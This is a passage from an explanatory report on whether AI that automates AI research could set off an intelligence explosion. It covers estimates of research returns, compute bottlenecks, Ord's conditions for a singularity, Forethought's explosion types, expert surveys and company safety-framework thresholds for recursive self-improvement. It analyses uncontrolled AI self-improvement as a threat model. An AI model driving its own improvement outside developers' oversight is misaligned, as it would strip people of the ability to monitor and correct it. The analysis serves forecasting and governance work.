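| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency after 1 year | 22-fold | 10-fold | 6.6-fold |
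| Total gain after 1.95 years | 100,000-fold | 90-fold | 25-fold |
| Doubling time after 1.95 years | 11 days | 110 days | 209 days |

With *r* = 1.5, the growth rate after *t* years is its starting value divided by 1 − 0.46*t*, where 0.46 is (λ − β) ln 10. It is ten times higher after about 1.95 years. At about 2.17 years the divisor reaches zero and the model diverges, which may or may not describe anything real. With λ and β swapped, the divisor is 1 + 0.46*t*. After 2.17 years the growth rate has halved, but efficiency has risen 32-fold.

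Most of the acceleration comes late. After a year, the growth rate of the company with *r* = 1.5 is still less than twice its starting value. Current estimates of efficiency growth differ by much more than that, so an outsider could easily miss the first year of a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compared how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. It used estimates of efficiency gains in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, on the reasoning that a more productive researcher publishes more.

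The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90 percent ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

Counting papers leaves out much of what goes into a frontier model, so Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring the inputs at OpenAI after November 2022. Each year, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency across the field roughly tripled. If computing power is given two-thirds of the weight, about its share of the research budget, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.96. This method ignores the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise *r*.

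All these figures describe research that people did. Ho and Whitfill use them to predict what would happen after full automation, when research effort would depend on the number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues make the same assumption and calculate how fast progress would accelerate. They average the estimates for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start from an efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so after about a year and a half progress is ten times faster, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes five weeks.

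That timetable is less certain than the value of *r* behind it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. Tadepalli's version of the equation doesn't allow values above 1. The threshold depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but their difference affects how fast progress accelerates. If λ were 0.6 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

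Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true *r* could be higher or lower. Most estimates omit improvements in post-training and in the software around the model, and including these would raise *r*. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to better methods may have come from more chips. They also measure how efficiently a company can train a model, while the number of AIs that can do research depends on how efficiently it can run them.

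Ho and Whitfill doubt that the equation itself holds under such extreme conditions. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply that effort by orders of magnitude. The equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, but real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

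### The computing-power bottleneck

In L = C · A, computing power is used only to run AI researchers, but the researchers also need chips for experiments. If a company gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, each one can test a tenth as much.

Ho and Whitfill show that including experimental computing in the model could turn a predicted acceleration into a slowdown. If research effort depends on labour and experimental computing in proportion to what companies spend on each, the shares are about one-third and two-thirds. With experimental computing fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise research effort by only 26 percent. The effective value of *r* would fall to a third, reducing the central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.63.

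Whether that correction is right depends on how well researchers can make up for scarce chips, which they might do by designing experiments more carefully or learning from small ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra labour can replace enough computing power to keep research effort growing. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives a condition for each case, assuming AI can fully replace human researchers.

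| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β, the same as r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's share of research is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for an explosion when σ is below 1 fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would already produce one. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends almost entirely on σ.

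Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more computing per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes. In the baseline model, σ is 2.58, well above 1.

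Their other model counts only near-frontier experiments, because a method that works on a small network may fail on a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to full size. Each of these tests needs more computing as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided a company's research computing by the size of its training runs to get the number of such experiments it could run. With this measure, they estimate σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

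The models give different results because a unit of computing got cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that a full-sized frontier experiment got more expensive relative to wages. In both models, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the relevant price is that of a unit of computing, they were choosing more of something that was getting cheaper, but if it is the cost of a full-sized experiment, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

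The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The weakest figure is research computing, which Whitfill and Wu set at one-third of training computing for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, which is the quantity their second model is about. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the result of −0.10 could be badly wrong.

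Better extrapolation from small training runs could remove the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and automated researchers might learn to do it more reliably. Better algorithms wouldn't remove the bottleneck on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs in the same proportion.

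Even a firm ceiling could leave room for a large burst of progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with σ of about 0.83, where chips limit research. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster. The acceleration wouldn't be self-sustaining, but that might not matter to people living through it.

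Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6-fold for changes that help equally at any scale. A company with a fixed supply of chips might therefore gain much less than past gains would imply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers looked for methods suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If they had expected no more chips, they might have looked for and found other kinds of improvement.

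### Before research is fully automated

The estimates of *r* apply to a situation that no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also applies while people still do part of the research. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.

Efficiency affects its own growth through more than one loop. Past progress directly makes further progress easier or harder. It also produces more capable AI, which helps with the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of each loop by multiplying the elasticities of all its steps, then add the strengths together. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1.

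The earlier example is a special case. With β = 0.4, the direct loop has strength 1 − β = 0.6. With full automation and λ = 0.6, the loop through AI researchers adds 0.6, and the total of 1.2 is above the threshold. If AI's contribution to research were only half as strong, that loop would add 0.3, for a total of 0.9, and progress would slow down unless people or chips were added from outside.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so the return to research is 1. They also estimate how strongly the index responds to efficiency. Together, these figures mean that each additional point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent for progress to accelerate by itself.

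For comparison, they look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the March 2026 survey, which is about 9 percent per point over those 16 points. A gain of 15 percent per point would have compounded to more than ninefold.

Nine percent is probably too high for that period. The figure relies on people's own estimates of their productivity, and faster staff don't speed up research by the same factor when experiments have to wait for chips. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap comes from a different model.

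The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 7 percent if efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, which is the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues collect, and the same 9 percent would then be enough. Their conclusion that progress isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but different estimates of the inputs could easily reverse it. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

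Crossing it once wouldn't guarantee that growth kept accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress. If two steps in training each use half the computing and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, total efficiency only doubles. METR saw something similar when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, well before human researchers ran out of ideas.

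Tadepalli also drops the assumption of full automation, and separates two kinds of improvement. AI can become able to do more of the research tasks, or it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already handles. Both have to improve quickly enough:

- If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law.
- If only the range of tasks grows, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more of them.

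The limit on the speed-up rises as the human share of the work shrinks. If people's share of project time falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the limit rises from 20-fold to 40-fold. If the share keeps shrinking fast enough, progress can keep accelerating even if people always do some of the work.

Tadepalli measures the range of tasks using METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks, far above the threshold of 1, while the return for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

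When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. The calculation reflects the spread of published estimates and leaves out experimental computing, so 49 percent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more useful result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 percent a year, for Gundlach's scale-independent gains, to more than threefold a year, for the falling cost of running models. Used alone, the lower estimate would put the efficiency return at about 0.1, and the higher would put it at about 1.4.

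### The reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) states the condition by analogy with epidemics. A disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person on average. The paper's "recursive reproduction number" measures whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next round of development.

The reproduction number is χ*a*/σ. *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder, which differs from Whitfill and Wu's σ. Suppose a small gain in capability could raise research productivity by 10 percent, half of that increase is lost in testing, review and integration, and the same gain makes further progress 4 percent harder.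 The reproduction number is then 5 divided by 4, or 1.25, so improvements build on each other.

With full automation and no delay, Burtsev's number equals *r*, or λ/β, where λ is the gain from extra AI labour and β is the growing difficulty. His version adds the fraction χ. A company with excellent AI researchers can still fall below the threshold because it can't check or use most of what they produce, while many people can still be involved at a company above the threshold, as long as they evaluate the AI's work efficiently.

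Burtsev also distinguishes self-amplification from speed. More staff and chips can make progress very fast while the reproduction number stays below 1, and a company can be above 1 while its progress still looks ordinary. If the example with *r* = 1.5 had started with efficiency doubling every ten years, the growth rate would have taken 65 years to rise tenfold. A steep benchmark curve is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration, and a shallow one doesn't rule it out. The time an improvement takes to lead to better research also limits how fast the amplification can go.

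The reproduction number can fall again as research gets harder, so an acceleration may stop until someone finds a new approach. Burtsev's simulations use illustrative values, and he does not estimate where any real company stands.

His model also covers laboratories that learn from each other. Two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1. A regulator who examined one company at a time could find each below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

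## How long each round takes, and whether growth could run to infinity

In the example with *r* = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 87 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 103 days, the second 89 and the third 78. Infinitely many doublings take only 793 days in total, so the company's efficiency passes every finite level within 2.17 years. This is a finite-time singularity. Cunningham and colleagues adopt the strictest definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires one.

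A company's records can't contain an infinite number, so the definition concerns the equation that best describes them. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. He thinks such equations can still be useful, because a curve that goes to infinity might describe progress well over many orders of magnitude before progress reaches some limit.

### Speeding up without reaching infinity

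Growth can keep accelerating forever and still be finite on every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, therefore distinguish two kinds of growth explosion:

- In a **Type I** explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given moment.
- In a **Type II** explosion, output becomes infinite by a fixed date.

Exponential growth is neither, because its growth rate is constant. Growth that speeds up from 100 percent a year to a ceiling of 1,000 percent is also neither.

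Their example of Type I is an economy where machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a constant rate. If we ignore wear and tear on the machines, output grows at a rate of *g* + *sA*, where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *s* is the share of output that people invest, and *A* is the level of technology. If *g* is 2 percent and *sA* starts at 3 percent, the economy grows by 5 percent in the first year. Technology doubles every 35 years, so growth reaches 8 percent after 35 years, 14 after 70 and 26 after 105. If machines also do all the research, technology speeds up its own improvement and the model becomes Type II.

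Output can become infinite even if people still do some of the work. In another of their models, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and this happens if technology raises output strongly enough. (Jones later noted an error in the published proof and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one.) But this model lets extra machine work make up for scarce human work. If machines can't substitute for people that well, the tasks left to people prevent the singularity.

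### When improvement comes in rounds

Most recent models of AI progress rule out Type I. They use a power law, dA/dt = kA^p, where *p* is the exponent 1 + λ − β from the research equation. Growth is exponential if *p* is exactly 1, and it reaches infinity in finite time if *p* is even slightly higher. Any faster-than-exponential growth in these models therefore leads to a singularity.

Ord shows that this results from choosing a power law. He replaces it with dA/dt = A log(A), so the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. Suppose A starts at 2 and first doubles after a year. It will have doubled 3 times after two years, 7 times after three, and 1,023 times after ten. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite. An equation like this could apply if AI researchers benefited slightly from each other's work, so that each one's contribution grew with the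 logarithm of their number. Ord considers this a narrow possibility, because duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily slow growth below this rate.

Ord's main argument is that AI improves in rounds rather than continuously. Each round has to finish before its gains can speed up the next, and the time a round takes is called the generation time. Ord compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a speaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to cross the room. A continuous equation works well enough for steps that short, but a round of AI development can take months.

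Capability that grows in rounds can stay finite where continuous growth would reach infinity. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current capability, starting from 1. Capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five rounds, or 15 months. In the continuous version of the same rule, capability becomes infinite after three months. With rounds it never does, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

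A singularity is still possible if the rounds get shorter. Ord's theorem states that growth in rounds has a singularity exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the **Zeno condition**, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can cross infinitely many ever-shorter distances.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount. This is the **boundlessness condition**.

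Rounds that take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the Zeno condition, because they never add up to more than two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink fast enough to meet it, because their total has no limit. Boundless capability growth is much easier to achieve. Adding 1 to capability every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. Adding 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on isn't enough, because capability never rises by more than 2 in total.

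Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. Here both start with a capability of 1 and a first round of one year. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability *A* by 2 to the power *A*. After 25 months it has completed four rounds and its capability is a number with 620 digits, but it has no singularity because it fails the Zeno condition. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. It reaches a singularity after about 101 years, but after 50 years its capability is only about 70. The strictest definition would count the slow process as an explosion and exclude the fast one, so it is a poor guide to danger.

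Doubling time can't replace generation time in the theorem. If a three-month round raises capability eightfold, the doubling time is one month. If the next round also takes three months and raises it 64-fold, the doubling time is about two weeks. The doubling time could keep falling towards zero this way without a singularity, because every round still takes three months.

The same reasoning applies to monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20 percent, then 30 percent. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows 310-fold in the first year and about 81 million-fold in two years, but it is finite in every month. A curve that does reach infinity can grow more slowly at first. One that gets there in ten months can start by growing 10 percent a month, rising to 11 percent after one month and 12.5 percent after two. Its growth rate is 100 percent a month after nine months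 and becomes infinite after ten.

### Doublings that keep halving in length

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff suggested that rounds could shrink fast enough if AIs took over the work of improving computers. In Ord's simplified version, the AIs run on the computers they improve, so when computing speed doubles, they work twice as fast and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings take four years in total, after which the computers are infinitely fast. Each round is one doubling here, so generation time and doubling time are the same.

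Solomonoff's own equations also include money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years at first, then faster as AI adds to the number of computer scientists. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much AI research capacity as all human computer scientists provide, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. For the middle level of spending, he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least 100-fold in about 11 years.

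If no doubling in the simplified example can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After those 46.5 months, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth doubling would have taken about three weeks, but now it and every later doubling take a month, so speed grows exponentially, at 4,096-fold a year. By month 48, when the original example reaches infinity, the computers have completed six doublings, a 64-fold increase. By month 58.5, they are 131,072 times as fast as at the start. There is no singularity, because the doublings have stopped getting shorter, but the growth is still enormous.

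The length of the shortest possible round greatly affects growth. If no round can take less than three months, the example reaches that limit after 45 months and then grows 16-fold a year.

Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential only because each round still doubles the speed. If later rounds also bring larger gains, growth can stay faster than exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay to the research equation, so the amount of AI labour depends on how good the software was some time earlier. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, because past progress has already determined how much labour is available until the delay has passed. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' estimates of λ and β, the number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a company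 that had gained 1,000-fold would reach a million-fold about six months later and a trillion-fold about six months after that. The proof applies only if all feedback passes through the delay, so it wouldn't cover a system that could also improve itself instantly.

Burtsev finds a related limit on how quickly improvements can amplify each other. If his reproduction number is 1.25 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, the effect of a small gain can grow by at most 56 percent a year, no matter how many chips or researchers the company adds. Shortening the cycle to three months would raise the limit to 144 percent.

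### What limits the length of a round

A company can repeat some improvements very quickly. Ord's example is redesigning the software around a model, which can take seconds. But this changes only a small part of what makes a model good at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

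Training a leading model takes about three months. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought examines whether this would prevent a software explosion. It starts from an estimate that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To keep training from holding up the faster research, a developer also has to halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. The pace of progress then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so progress still accelerates, but about 20 percent more slowly.

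That calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which full automation arrives while training runs still take 100 days and software is improving about ten times as fast as today. In a typical case, software efficiency goes to infinity after five months if retraining isn't necessary and after 16 months if it is. If the first training run takes only 30 days, the time with retraining falls to ten months. Forethought concludes that an explosion would be unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still took three months at the start. But its analysis leaves out improvements that don't require a new model, such as more efficient ways of running an existing one, which could speed up the process.

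Both calculations let training times shrink without limit, as the Zeno condition requires. Forethought acknowledges that the delay could be much longer if companies can't split training across enough chips. This will likely become a problem eventually, because each adjustment of a model's weights builds on the previous one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, identify expensive experiments as a second bottleneck and argue that companies may be able to work around both. Workarounds could allow a long period of acceleration, but a singularity would require them to keep working until a round took almost no time.

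### Three types of explosion

AI can also help design and manufacture chips, where the delays are longer. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes explosions by which parts of this process AI has to improve. The table gives its rough estimates, with room for growth measured in effective computing power, which counts both the quantity of computing and the efficiency of the software.

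| Type | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and other software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to update factories and make new chips | 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build factories | 90% | 10^23-fold |

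The types with longer delays are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of chip research has led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar, a much better return than Forethought expects from software research. In chip production, twice as many robots could build new robots twice as fast, and any improvement in their design would make growth faster than exponential. The estimates assume that regulation and conflict don't interfere and that AI can take over all the work, which for a full-stack explosion includes mining, construction and running the factories.

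A software explosion could also stall before a slower one began. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about 1,000-fold very quickly and then slows. Chip technology and production later drive progress, slowly at first because of their delays and eventually extremely fast. In another scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate by themselves, so the process begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024.

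The delays might shrink as AI improves the technology behind them. Forethought thinks effective computing power could conceivably come to double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. It points out that developers could test some improvements to finished models within a day, and that the number of fruit flies, and therefore of fly brains, can double in days. Neither example shows that a whole round could take a day. Forethought expects improvements to finished models to run out, after which training time would again determine how long a round takes, and a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can.

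With such short doublings, the room for growth would soon run out. A 10^12-fold gain in software is about 40 doublings, which would take 40 days at one doubling a day. The same gain would take ten years at one doubling per three-month training run, or three years at a tenfold gain per run.

Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts exponential at a speed set by human researchers, then becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth could become exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as capability approaches its own limit.

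### How the choice of measure changes the answer

As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard player rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord sees no agreement on which scale is natural for AI capability in general.

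Taking a logarithm can't remove a singularity, though. If a quantity passes every finite level by month ten, so does its logarithm. The strictest definition therefore has an advantage over definitions based on acceleration, because growth that meets it on one scale also meets it on the other.

Other changes of scale can remove a singularity. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right makes a mistake about once every 100 tasks. At 99.9 percent it makes one about every 1,000 tasks, and at 100 percent it never makes one. The average time between failures becomes infinite, although accuracy has risen by only one percentage point. This jump to infinity can even happen in a single round. Ord's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem assumes that each round adds a finite amount to the chosen measure.

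METR's time horizon could also become infinite if a model completed every kind of task in the test without error. Such a model wouldn't be infinitely intelligent, and it could still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover.

A singularity in one quantity also needn't spread to others. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while economic growth hasn't accelerated. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. If AI made some essential tasks infinitely productive but could barely improve others, the slowly improving tasks would determine how fast the economy grew.

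### What measurements over a limited period can show

Ord uses "explosion" to mean growth that heads for infinity. He concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve. An explosion depends on how every later round goes, and any finite series of measurements could continue either way. He would count accelerating progress as some evidence for an explosion and slowing progress as some evidence against, but he also wants to know how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they can fall.

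World population illustrates the problem. Li and colleagues describe a 1960 paper in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite a month before that date. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of the paper, and nobody could have predicted this from how well the curve fitted past data.

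Small errors in *r* also matter a lot when *r* is near 1. Li and colleagues use an illustrative range of values for *r*. In 74 percent of cases *r* is above 1, which leads to a singularity in the continuous model. Half of those cases reach it within about 17 months, but 15 percent take more than five years and 7 percent take more than ten. The average time is infinite because cases with *r* barely above 1 take so long.

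Ord's conclusion is correct for singularities but shouldn't be applied to every definition of an explosion. Whether efficiency grew faster this year than last depends only on those two years, and measurements can show whether it did if they are accurate enough. The floor on generation time is still a good reason to doubt that growth will reach infinity, whatever the measurements show.

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could detect acceleration. The observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows the original pace, and has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating at one particular rate. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs eight or nine improvements to be right 95 percent of the time, and by then only about a tenth of the expected time to the singularity is left. If each improvement adds 5 percent, the observer needs about 45, but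 more than 40 percent of the time remains. Real observers know much less, and no fixed number of observations can rule out an arbitrarily weak acceleration.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. He didn't conclude that it would be safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. He suggested that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Companies already know how long their training runs take, so generation times would be much easier to measure than intelligence. A fall in generation time from three months to three weeks would be an early sign that rounds were getting shorter, even if benchmark scores were still rising at their usual pace.

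## Definitions by compressed time

Many forecasters and companies measure how much progress fits into a year or a month, compared with some earlier period. They do this because a company can use its records to check whether one year brought as much progress as the previous three, but not to show that growth is heading for infinity.

The speedup is the time the progress would once have taken divided by the time it took. Six years of progress in two years is a threefold speedup, and two years of progress in a month is a 24-fold speedup. Expressing the definitions as speedups makes them comparable, although they measure speedups in different things.

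### Years of AI progress in months

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". They compare it with the last few years, when progress was rapid but largely steady. Their definition covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in 11 months is about 2.2 times the pace otherwise expected, while five years in two months is 30 times. They say in a note that a precise test is tricky and leave it for future work.

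Ho and Whitfill's phrase, multiple years of progress in a single year, implies a pace of at least two that lasts for a year.

METR (2025) chose a number in between, a more than threefold increase in the rate of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as six years of progress, from 2018 to 2024, compressed into two. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record, how likely such an increase was. The experts' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. This was a pilot study, with groups so small that one or two people changing their minds could noticeably move a median.

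### A tenfold speed-up in technology

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group read a short argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than tenfold) within less than five years.

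The researchers then judged how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Of the 299 who answered, 29 percent chose "likely" or "quite likely", 24 percent "about even chance", and 47 percent "unlikely" or "quite unlikely". The median answer was "about even chance", as in 2022.

The argument assumes that AI already does nearly all research, and it concludes only that a tenfold speed-up could follow. A researcher might call the argument correct while putting the chance of such a speed-up at 15 percent, so this result does not imply a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion.

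AI Impacts asked another group of 298 researchers a clearer question. They were to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimate the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median estimate was 20 percent within two years of that point and 80 percent within thirty. A further 282 researchers estimated the chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions, with medians of 10 and 60 percent over the same periods.

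Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence. That fits the two-year figures, but the thirty-year figures show that most respondents expected a dramatic speed-up eventually, so they doubted only that it would come quickly.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the medians for the tenfold speed-up after that point were the same in both surveys, as they had been in 2016.

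Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. They answered in October 2023, well before AI wrote most of the code at any leading company. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* listed those results as still to come.

### Doublings of world output

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world economic output to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. In the wording that Cunningham quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

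Takeoff is slow if world output grows by 20 percent a year for four years, which slightly more than doubles it, and then doubles again in the fifth year. Takeoff is fast if output grows by 4 percent a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth. The four-year doubling has to come first because any one-year doubling also falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles, unless the economy shrank over the other three years.

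The test concerns how much warning people get from economic growth, since output ends up doubling in a year in both examples. "Slow" is also relative. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 2008 that the world economy doubled every 15 years or so. By that standard, a four-year doubling is nearly four times the usual pace and a one-year doubling is 15 times. Hanson thought output might start doubling every week to every month, which is between 180 and about 780 times the usual pace.

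Other economists define explosive growth by a yearly rate. William Nordhaus used 20 percent, which doubles output in 3.8 years and is about four times Hanson's pace. Tom Davidson used 30 percent, which is nearly six times Hanson's pace. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also chose 30 percent, but they measure it from the highest output of any earlier year. Without that condition, an economy that lost 30 percent of its output in a war and recovered within a year would count as explosive, because it would have grown by 43 percent.

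An explosion in AI progress might not show up in any of these figures for some time. Chan and colleagues mention that even AI better than humans at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because scientific experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and companies must follow regulations. A government that waited for world output to double would rely on the slowest of these indicators.

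### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of danger. In 2025, three companies' frameworks included a level for AI that speeds up AI research, and all three defined that level at least partly by the pace of progress.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 reserved its highest level, "Critical", for a model capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning fully automated AI research. It gave two signs of this capability. One is an AI agent better than any human research scientist, and the other is a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

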